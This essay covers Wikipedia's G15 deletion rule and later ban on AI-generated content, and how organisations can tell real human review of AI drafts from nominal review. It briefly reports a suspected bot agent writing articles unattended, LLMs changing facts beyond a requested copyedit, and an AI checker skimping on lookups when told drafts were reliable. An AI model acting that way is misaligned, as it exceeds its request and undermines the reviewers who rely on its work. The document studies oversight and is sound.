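Wikipedia's rule is criterion G15 of its speedy-deletion policy, "LLM-generated pages without human review", where LLMs are large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Deleting a page normally takes a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, but administrators can skip it in clear cases such as vandalism. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument that AI pages should be added to those cases because people can now generate bogus content quickly and editors need to be able to delete it just as quickly.

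WikiProject AI Cleanup is a group of editors who find and repair faulty AI text. Its summary of the rules, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, explains that criterion G15 covers pages that only an LLM could plausibly have produced and that "can be assumed not to have undergone reasonable human review". Both conditions must hold, so G15 doesn't cover a page that someone drafted with a chatbot and then checked properly, or a careless page that a person wrote unaided.

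In December 2025 the criterion accepted three signs, according to the group's advice page, *Signs of AI writing*:

1. **Text addressed to the chatbot's user.** Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the examples "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and "Up to my last training update".
2. **References that don't exist.** These include invented papers and books.
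3. **Citations that don't fit.** Slashdot's example is beetle research cited in an article on computer science.

The advice page also lists dozens of weaker signs, such as frequent em dashes, curly quotation marks and promotional words. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* reports that, under the deletion policy, these signs "should not, on their own, serve as the sole basis" for deciding that AI wrote a page.

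### Signs of AI and signs of missing review

The three accepted signs are evidence of missing review because a reviewer would probably have removed them. Anyone who reads a page to the end should notice a sentence in which a chatbot offers further help. A reference to an invented book shows only that nobody checked that claim against its source, since someone may have read the whole page carefully without looking up the book. But a review of an encyclopedia article is hardly reasonable if it leaves out the sources.

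Some evidence proves AI use without casting doubt on the review. ChatGPT may add a tag with its name to the end of a link it supplies. WikiProject AI Cleanup treats the tag as proof that ChatGPT was involved, but not that it wrote the text, because some editors use AI to find sources for existing text. An editor who reads such a source before citing it has reviewed it properly.

| What the administrator finds | Evidence of AI use | Evidence of missing review |
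|---|---|---|
| Em dashes or curly quotation marks | Weak | None |
| A ChatGPT tag in a link | Conclusive | None on its own |
| "I hope this helps!" | Very strong | Strong |
| A book that doesn't exist | Fairly strong | Strong for the claim it supports |
| A real source on an unrelated subject | Moderate | Strong for the claim it supports |

AI use is listed as only moderately likely in the last row because people and software also produce such citations. Between 2018 and 2023, a flaw in one of Wikipedia's editing tools led many editors to accidentally cite the wrong medical papers, including a paper on rat livers in a list of Disney television films.

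### One draft in front of an administrator

Suppose an employee of the water-filter company asks a chatbot for a Wikipedia article on the history of ceramic filters and pastes the answer into a draft. The draft has 12 references, including a book with ISBN 978-0-415-73826-4 (an ISBN is the number that identifies a published book). Its last line is "Would you like me to expand the section on maintenance?"

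The administrator can test the ISBN without finding the book. In a valid 13-digit ISBN, the digits multiplied alternately by 1 and 3 add up to a multiple of ten. Here the total is 122, so the ISBN is invalid. Wikipedia's citation templates display a warning for invalid ISBNs, so the employee probably had the warning on screen and left the reference as it was.

An invalid ISBN doesn't prove that the book is invented, since mistyping any single digit of a real one also makes the check fail. A valid ISBN is only weak evidence that the book exists, because if a chatbot made up the digits at random, one number in ten would pass. So the administrator searches library catalogues for the title and author, and in this case finds neither.

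The draft's last line could also have a more innocent explanation. An editor might have written the article, asked a chatbot only to tidy the grammar, and pasted back its closing question along with the corrections. The page's history can help the administrator decide. If the whole text arrived in a single edit, with the question and the invented book already in it, the administrator can reasonably conclude that an LLM generated the page and that nobody reviewed it properly, which is enough for deletion under G15.

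This evidence doesn't prove that the other 11 references are false, that the employee meant to deceive anyone, or that ceramic filters don't deserve an article. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* advises speedy deletion when the page isn't worth keeping. Otherwise, it advises editors to rewrite the page or cut it to a stub without the generated text, and to remove any invented reference along with the content it supposedly supports.

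### From unreviewed text to generated text

G15 allowed people to publish AI text that they had reviewed. Over the following months, Wikipedia's editors withdrew most of that permission. On 24 November 2025 they adopted a short guideline that LLMs "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline didn't cover adding AI text to existing articles.

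On 20 March 2026 editors voted 40 to 2 for a broader rule, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) now prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may use an LLM to suggest changes to their own writing and adopt some after human review, as long as the LLM adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under a separate guideline.

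The first exception soon became narrower. On 23 March, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quoted it as allowing LLMs to suggest "refinements". By 27 March, the version in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allowed only "basic copyedits". Both versions warn that an LLM can go beyond the request and change a sentence so that its source no longer supports it. For example, an editor might ask for a smoother sentence and the LLM might change "up to three months" to "three months", which the cited source doesn't say.

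The ban didn't replace G15. A page that someone generated in April and then checked line by line breaks the new guideline but doesn't meet the G15 criterion for speedy deletion.

### Should the rule be about review or about AI?

The argument for judging text by whether someone reviewed it is that unchecked claims do the harm, whatever tool produced them. Wiki Education, an organisation that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia, spot-checked new editors' work in 2025, mainly to see whether their citations were real. It found more and more text that showed signs of AI, but concluded in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that using AI "wasn't necessarily problematic". Editors had also resisted blanket rules for years, partly because Wikipedia already relied on some automation and partly because AI tools might help them later.

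A ban can also discourage honest editors from disclosing that they used AI, the same drawback as King Features' ban for freelancers.

The strongest argument on the other side is that generated articles shift work onto volunteers. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract in which editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. An article with 12 references takes a minute to generate, but checking it takes an hour if a volunteer spends five minutes on each reference. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup who proposed the March rule, told 404 Media that editors "were being overwhelmed" by reports about LLMs. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles. Lebleu told Adair that an agent could "run wild 24 hours per day".

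A review rule also relies on the submitter to decide how much checking is enough. Hannah Clover, another editor, liked the new guideline because it was simple and clear. Others value human writing for its own sake, and IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the aim as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". David Lovett, a veteran editor, thought even the new rule was too lenient.

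The argument about workload seems decisive for a site that depends on unpaid reviewers. It is weaker for a company that pays people both to generate text and to check it, since the company bears the cost of its own drafts. The ban doesn't make AI text easier to recognise. It works best on people who read and follow it, and for everyone else administrators still depend on what they can find in the page and its history.

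### When the traces are gone

The employee with the ceramic-filter draft could delete the chatbot's question and the invented book in under a minute. The draft would then lack both of the signs that justified deleting it, but its other references would be no better checked. WikiProject AI Cleanup asks its volunteers not to treat such signs as the problem to fix, because removing them can make the deeper faults harder to find. In September 2026 Wikipedia's editing software began to warn people who paste text containing certain hidden traces of a chatbot. The warning may make some of them stop and check, but it also shows the others what to remove.

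A leftover phrase in an AI draft is strong evidence that nobody reviewed it, but the absence of one is almost no evidence of review. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all AI drafts have been properly reviewed, and that a leftover phrase appears in one in ten unreviewed drafts but only one in a thousand reviewed drafts. If a draft contains such a phrase, the chance that nobody reviewed it is 0.1 ÷ 0.101, or 99%. If it doesn't, the chance is still 0.9 ÷ 1.899, or 47%, barely below the 50% that an administrator would have assumed before opening it.

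Newer models also leave fewer traces. Many can search the web, so their references more often exist. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that newer models invent less but that the problem remained "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Lebleu said in October that AI now often finds a real source and describes it wrongly. A Taiwanese news report (林, 2026, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*) describes an AI-written passage in an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage cited real German and French sources, but they were off-topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

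Checking links or ISBNs wouldn't have caught that. Somebody had to read the sources. In another example from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a passage about the philosopher Edmund Burke cited page 12 of a real book by the politician Barry Goldwater. A search of the book for "Burke" found nothing. One volunteer has built an AI tool that looks for such mismatches, but Lebleu says it makes mistakes too.

When a page's text provides too little evidence, editors can consider who wrote it. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content applies to people with a known history of AI use. Editors may undo such a person's changes without reviewing them if the person is blocked for AI use, has stopped editing or has agreed to the clean-up, or if a public discussion has approved it. The changes must also match the timing and pattern of edits that were very likely AI-made. If the person is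 the only significant author of an article, an editor can propose it for deletion, and an administrator can delete it after five days if nobody objects.

Anyone can restore the material, but they must first review the content and its sources closely and take responsibility for it. Nobody has to prove that the original author skipped the review, because someone else must now review the text before it can return. This works like an approval gate that editors add after publication. But some accurate work will disappear because nobody has time to check it.

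### False alarms

Careful writers can also come under suspicion. The March guideline acknowledges that some people write like LLMs and requires more than stylistic evidence for sanctions. Curly quotation marks can come from a word processor, and a link that looks dead to one editor may work for another through a university library. Detection software also makes mistakes, so even a very high score is not a valid ground for speedy deletion.

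According to research that WikiProject AI Cleanup cites, people who use LLMs heavily can tell whether AI generated an article about 90% of the time, while people who rarely use them do only slightly better than chance. The project tells expert users that if they tag ten pages as AI-generated, about one of those tags is probably wrong, but the error rate is higher if most of the pages they check are human-written. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI had helped create about 5% of 3,000 new articles from August 2024. Among 1,000 such articles, an expert who is right 90% of the time about both kinds would correctly tag 45 of the 50 AI articles and wrongly tag 95 of the 950 human ones, so about two-thirds of the tags (95 of 140) would be wrong.

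In practice editors look hardest at pages that already seem odd, so they probably do much better than that. If half of the pages they examined were AI-made, the group's figure of one in ten would be right. But the calculation still supports G15's narrow list of signs, because editors who looked for a chatbot-like style would flag far more innocent writers than editors who looked for sentences in which the chatbot addresses its user.

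No one seems to have published figures on how many G15 deletions were mistaken. The deletions can be counted from Wikipedia's public log, but reading the deleted pages to judge them again requires administrator access. Even then, a second review could identify only the mistakes where the author had clearly reviewed the text, because a page with one invented reference may still have had an editor who checked all the others.

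## How to tell real review from nominal review

Wikipedia's administrators have to judge a review from the text it left behind. An organisation that runs its own approval step can also time its reviewers, test them and look at what they stopped. The five questions for any approval step show where the earlier cases were weak:

| Case | Must a person act first? | Can that person stop the text? | Knowledge and sources? | Enough time? | Does anyone check that the review happens? |
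|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent on WordPress.com | Only if the agent asks, or its account can't publish | Yes | Up to the owner | Up to the owner | No |
| Meta's and Google's ad tools | For some features | Often only by opting out | Incomplete previews | Not for hundreds of versions | No |
| MJ Rathbun | No | Yes, but the operator didn't look | Yes | Yes | No |
| CNET | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only after outsiders found errors |
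| Sun-Times supplement | Yes | Yes | Available, but nobody used them | Yes | No |
| Ars Technica | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little, for a sick reporter on deadline | Not for quotations |
| Wikipedia | Not for most edits | Usually only afterwards | Varies | Too little | Yes, after publication |

The last column is the weakest. Before publication, nobody in these cases made sure that a reviewer had compared the text with its sources.

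An approval step before publication would have helped Rathbun's operator and the advertisers whose images changed after they had approved them. Another such step would have added little at CNET, the Sun-Times and Ars Technica, where people could already have stopped the text. CNET's editors worked on their drafts and missed the errors, while nobody at the Sun-Times read the supplement. Readers see a false statement under a trusted name in both cases, so telling a failed review from a missing one takes measurements from inside the organisation.

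### Capacity

An editor who reads 240 words a minute needs 100 seconds to read a 400-word draft. If the draft makes five factual claims and each takes two minutes to check, that adds 10 minutes. At 11 minutes and 40 seconds per draft, one person can review about 41 drafts in eight hours without a break. Reviewing 200 would take almost 39 hours, so an editor who approves 200 a day can't be checking them all.

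Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' available time. For the 200 drafts, V × L is 2,333 minutes and C is 480, so the editor has about a fifth of the time required. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that examiners whose promotion cut their hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

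Hiring more reviewers may not solve the problem for long. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the shortage by only 2.6 years. But Naito is writing about places such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit material, whereas a company can choose to generate fewer drafts.

The capacity test can show that a review is impossible, but not that it happened. An editor with 41 drafts and a free day may still skim them all. The test is also easy to game because it depends on an estimate of the work. If a manager counts two claims in each draft instead of five, the same editor will appear able to review 84 drafts a day. Recording the time spent on each draft helps a little, but only until reviewers learn to leave the page open while they do something else.

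### Rejection rate

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts (5%) are faulty and that reviewers change or reject 10 (1%). The reviewers caught at most 10 of the 50 faulty drafts (20%), and fewer if any of the drafts they changed or rejected were good.

This calculation needs a fault rate from somewhere other than the reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the system. A second editor could carefully check 100 of the 990 drafts that went through unchanged. If four are faulty, about 40 of the 990 probably are, which again gives a catch rate of 20%. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 39%, and the second editor may have missed some faults too.

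A high rejection rate proves much less than a low one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that frequent correction doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. If a company counts every edit, reviewers can meet any target by making cosmetic ones. An editor who reviews 1,000 drafts, changes "lifespan" to "life" in 50 of them and leaves 50 wrong numbers alone has the same 5% edit rate as one who corrects those numbers instead.

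Counting only the edits that change a fact would be better than counting every edit, though someone has to decide which edits qualify. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* suggests also looking at the reasons for rejections, the time spent on review and the reviewers' training, and reading individual cases alongside the figures.

### Seeded errors

Planting known mistakes in drafts measures the catch rate more directly. If reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted mistakes, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%. That is precise enough to distinguish this review from one that catches 20%, but not to rank individual reviewers. If five reviewers share the 60 mistakes equally, one who catches 9 of 12 could have a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 91%.

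The type of error planted matters as much as the number. At the rates Beck and colleagues measured, the same reviewers would catch about 49 of 60 simple slips but only 19 of 60 errors that take knowledge of specialist rules to spot, so a manager can inflate the score by planting typing mistakes.

Errors taken from published corrections may not resemble those in AI drafts. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. The most common type was a wrong name, such as Washington State for Oregon State, with 57 cases. Another 26 involved a wrong unit or a number of the wrong size, such as two tons for 20,000. The researchers found almost none of these last two types among AI errors from two existing test collections. An organisation that reviews AI drafts should therefore base its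 seeded errors on faults it has already found in AI drafts.

Airports have long used a similar test. Software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of real passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the object was fake. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

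Screeners who found more of the fake items were also more likely to find the real ones, which is good evidence that planted tests measure something useful. But screeners found a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so the scores overstated how well they detected real ones. Some fakes look artificial, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this may undermine the test. Scores at the airport also rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images.

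Even a rough comparison of individual screeners took about 100 fake images each. Reaching the minimum reliability that Buser and colleagues recommend when a low score has consequences for the person took an average of 214. If an editor reviews 41 drafts a day and 2.9% contain a seed, the rate that airport aimed for, reaching 100 seeds would take about 84 working days. At five posts a week, it would take 13 years. A small company can test its editor with a dozen seeds and discuss what the editor missed, but it shouldn't base a bonus on the score.

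The obvious danger is that a seeded error gets published. The organisation would then have written a false statement on purpose and released it by accident. A safe procedure might work like this:

1. The software copies a draft, plants the error in the copy and holds the original back.
2. The server refuses to publish the copy, or any later version of it, even if a reviewer approves it. If the server can't tell whether a draft is seeded, it publishes nothing.
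3. When the reviewer approves or rejects the copy, the software reveals the error and withdraws the copy.
4. The reviewer then examines the original from the beginning.

The block has to cover later versions of the draft because a reviewer may fix a comma and miss the planted number. The edited copy would have a new hash, so a list of forbidden hashes wouldn't stop it. The last step resembles an airport safeguard that requires the screener to inspect the bag again without the fake image. Without that step, a reviewer who has just found the planted error may assume the rest of the draft is fine.

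Reviewers can cheat on the test by warning each other about seeds, so the organisation has to keep replacing the seeds. Reviewers can also pass by rejecting nearly everything. Unlike the airport's system, a publisher can measure false alarms, by counting how many good drafts reviewers reject or make worse.

### Published harm

The number of faulty items that reach readers is the number of drafts, times the share that are faulty, times the share of faults that reviewers miss. With 200 drafts a day, a 5% fault rate and a 70% catch rate, 200 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 3 faulty items reach readers each day. With a 20% catch rate, the number is 8 a day, or 2,000 in a year of 250 working days. Because the seeded test results are uncertain, the true number in the first case could be anywhere from about 2 to 4.3 a day.

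Organisations don't see this number. Naito notes that they respond to the errors they detect. In this example, detected errors fall from seven a day to two when the catch rate falls from 70% to 20%, so a manager who looked only at the log might conclude that the AI had improved.

Better drafts don't guarantee fewer published faults either. If the fault rate halves to 2.5% but the company now publishes 600 drafts a day, reviewers must catch 15 faulty drafts a day instead of 10.

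Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes calculating how much time an escaped error would have to take up before a faster way of working stopped being worthwhile. Suppose there are five faults per 100 drafts, and a full review takes 11 minutes and 40 seconds and catches 70% of them, while skimming takes 2 minutes and 24 seconds and catches 20%. Skimming saves 9.3 minutes per draft but lets through 2.5 more faults per 100 drafts, so it is worthwhile only if the average fault takes less than 9.3 ÷ 0.025 ≈ 370 minutes to deal with, or a little over six hours. The formula's main weakness is that it counts a misspelled name and a wrong drug dose as one fault each.

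A misspelled name probably costs less than that, and a false health claim probably costs much more. The person who saves the nine minutes often isn't the one who spends the six hours. A company can make its number look better by counting only its own costs, or only the faults that readers report.

### Authority, sources and quotas

These conditions are harder to put into numbers. To check a reviewer's authority, an auditor could ask to see the last few drafts the reviewer stopped and what happened to them. If the drafts were published anyway, the reviewer had no authority. If there are none, the auditor can have a reviewer reject a harmless test post and see whether the software publishes it.

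*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that where an employer measures throughput, overriding the system must not hurt a reviewer's career. An employer can have a fair written policy and still set a weekly target that penalizes anyone who follows it. An auditor should therefore check both the policy and how the reviewer's manager calculates bonuses.

An easy way to test whether a reviewer can reach the sources is to open ten approved drafts on the reviewer's own screen and try to open the source for each claim. If a source does not open, the reviewer could not have checked the claim against it on that screen. Records of which links a reviewer opened also help, but a reviewer who knows about them can click every link without reading anything.

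Quotas and deadlines change both which drafts people check and how long they take. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, a professor there who studies public policy on algorithms, describes overseers who "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this effect mathematically. In the model, a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates its risk and checks only those whose risk is above a threshold. As the queue grows, each minute of checking delays more work, so the reviewer raises the threshold and spends less effort on a draft of the same apparent risk.

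An auditor should check how much time editors have for each draft on the busiest days, because an average taken over a quiet month would hide a shortage. If 80 drafts are waiting, an editor with eight hours has six minutes for each. If a draft makes five claims, that is enough time to read it and check two of them.

### Should a person approve every item?

One position is that a person should approve everything, however long it takes, because publication is hard to undo and the approver's name makes it clear who decided. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tests an AI system for social science research. Its measure of success suits this view because the lead researcher's refusal to approve a flawed study counts as a success at containing the failure, even though the system has produced nothing to publish.

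The standard objection to having a person approve everything is that approval becomes rubber-stamping as volume rises. The capacity test supports this objection when one editor has 200 drafts a day, but not when the editor has 41. A company can keep universal approval if it limits its output or hires five reviewers. The cost seems justified for health claims or accusations against named people, but it is harder to defend for 200 minor product descriptions a day.

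The second position is to review by risk, with full human review for sensitive content, and automated checks and sampling for the rest. Suppose 30 of the 200 drafts make claims about health, prices or named people. Reviewing them fully takes 350 minutes, which leaves the editor time to examine 11 of the other 170. The company publishes the remaining 159 unread. Its log should record them as unread so that nobody mistakes them for approved work.

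*How to Automate AI Content Approval Before Publishing* (Baxter-Read, 2026), from the software vendor Markup AI, describes a system that scores each draft. Drafts above a threshold move forward automatically, and others go to an automatic rewrite or a person. Markup AI promises that customers can approve faster "without approving blind", but it doesn't report what share of faulty drafts the scoring catches. If drafts above the threshold go straight to the public, the system is publishing automatically, with a filter but no human review.

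A draft in the wrong tier may get no human review. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) examined 300 pages that an AI-assisted process had assigned a lower priority. A model marked 42 of them (14%) as serious candidates for review, including 15 of 60 pages with medical content but none of 30 pages with few warning signs. These figures don't show how often the process fails overall, because the sample overrepresented risky pages and the model's labels aren't confirmed errors. They do suggest sampling lower-priority drafts mostly from sensitive subjects, where misplaced pages may be more common.

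How well the software checks the rest depends heavily on the kind of error. The best evidence is for references:

| Test | What the checker had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *HALLMARK* | False or altered academic references | The two best independent models caught 91–92%, with 15–16% false alarms |
| *Who Checks the Citations?* | Errors planted in excerpts from legal briefs | A GPT-5 agent caught 84.4% overall, but 52.8% of wrong page numbers |
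| Iwamoto and colleagues | Wrong words and numbers planted in newspaper articles | GPT-5.4 scored 52% on a measure that combines catches and false alarms |

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, also tested a two-stage system that sent only doubtful references to a language model. It caught 99%, with about 4% false alarms. The researchers treat this result as an upper bound because they had developed the first stage alongside the test.

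False alarms matter because faulty references are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 references are faulty. A checker that catches 92% of faulty references and wrongly flags 16% of good ones would flag about 18 faulty references and 157 good ones, so roughly nine in ten flags would be wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that a person still has to review every flag. Their test also covers only whether a reference is accurate, so it wouldn't detect a real source that doesn't support the claim. Wikipedia's volunteers increasingly face that problem.

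In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found that their legal checker had trouble when it couldn't reach a source, much as a human editor would. Its overall score implies that only about four in ten of its flags were correct. The models that Iwamoto and colleagues tested had no outside sources, which may explain much of their poor result. Newer models would probably do better on all three tests.

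An AI reviewer can also rely too much on a draft. Lijo had one check briefs containing nine figures each against company filings. When Lijo told it the drafts' true error rate, it checked more figures as that rate rose, but it tended to check either all of them or none. When Lijo told it that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, it looked up seven fewer figures and missed an error in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. An organisation should therefore set the number of lookups itself rather than leave it to the model.

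Naito objects more generally that someone must verify the verifier. That is a reason to keep sampling, but automated checks can still be useful. If a checker wrongly flags 16% of the good drafts in the lower tier, the editor has about 26 false alarms a day. Checking them at two minutes each takes 52 minutes and reduces the daily sample from 11 drafts to six. The organisation has to decide whether the errors the checker finds are worth the lost samples. In the EU, the organisation must also label texts on matters of public interest that only software has reviewed.

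A company has to sample many drafts before it can justify checking less. In Lijo's example, looking for faults in a draft takes five minutes on average, fixing one takes 10, and dealing with a published fault takes 600. Checking is then not worthwhile if fewer than 5 ÷ (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85% of drafts are faulty. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a company needs to check 352 drafts and find no faults. One editor could check that many in about nine days, but at six a day it would take almost 12 weeks. The result would apply only to that kind of draft, and a new model would be a reason to start again.

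*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) also recommends full reviews of randomly chosen cases. Random choice matters because a manager who picks the sample can pick easy drafts, and a writer who knows which subjects get full review can avoid it by describing a health claim as product information.

### Is nominal review worse than none?

The third position is that nominal review is itself harmful. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found that people mostly can't do the oversight required, yet the policies make faulty tools seem acceptable, which lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the results. Treating constant agreement as proof of a sham review doesn't solve the problem, because people who override an algorithm often make its decisions worse.

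Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the reactor core. Misled by other readings, the operators shut off emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish sees a similar pattern in the coverage of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Reports focused far more on the pilots than on the sensors, which Airbus had already begun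 replacing.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and months of inquiries took place before the accidents became widely known. A reviewer is in a worse position because publishing errors usually become public before any inquiry, and the approval log immediately shows who approved the content.

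The editor with 200 drafts fits Elish's description. The company set the quota, removed the sources and made rejection slow, but the log shows 200 approvals in the editor's name. Benj Edwards at Ars Technica fits it less well because, although he was ill, he could have compared the quotations with the blog post. The capacity test helps separate the two cases, since it is hard to blame an editor for missing an error when the check takes more than 11 minutes and the editor has two minutes and 24 seconds per draft.

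Some recent evidence suggests that blame moves in this way. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), many mock jurors blamed an AI system for the harm in a case. When the researchers removed the AI from the list of parties jurors could blame, its share of the blame often moved to the person who had used it, to the victim, or to both. An employee who approves drafts isn't in quite the same position as that user, but the employer can't assign legal fault to the AI either.

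Even a weak review reduces the number of faulty drafts published if total output stays the same, which is the obvious reply to Green. With a 20% catch rate, the company publishes 8 faulty drafts a day instead of 10, and reviewers may catch some of the worst from the headline alone. But the company would also publish 8 a day if it produced 160 drafts and reviewed none. If the approval step reassures managers enough to raise output from 160 drafts a day to more than 200, readers see more errors than they would have without it. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is in publishing.

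Green's subject, government use of algorithms, also differs from marketing and publishing. A person denied a public benefit because of a bad algorithm has far more at stake than someone who reads a poor product description, and government agencies answer to the public in ways that companies don't.

Green does not want to remove people either. He proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public must then have a chance to review that justification before the agency can adopt the tool. A publisher could copy the first step by running a seeded test at its planned volume and launching only if reviewers catch enough of the seeded errors. The second step has no close equivalent in a private company, where the managers who judge the result may also be the ones who want the extra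 posts.
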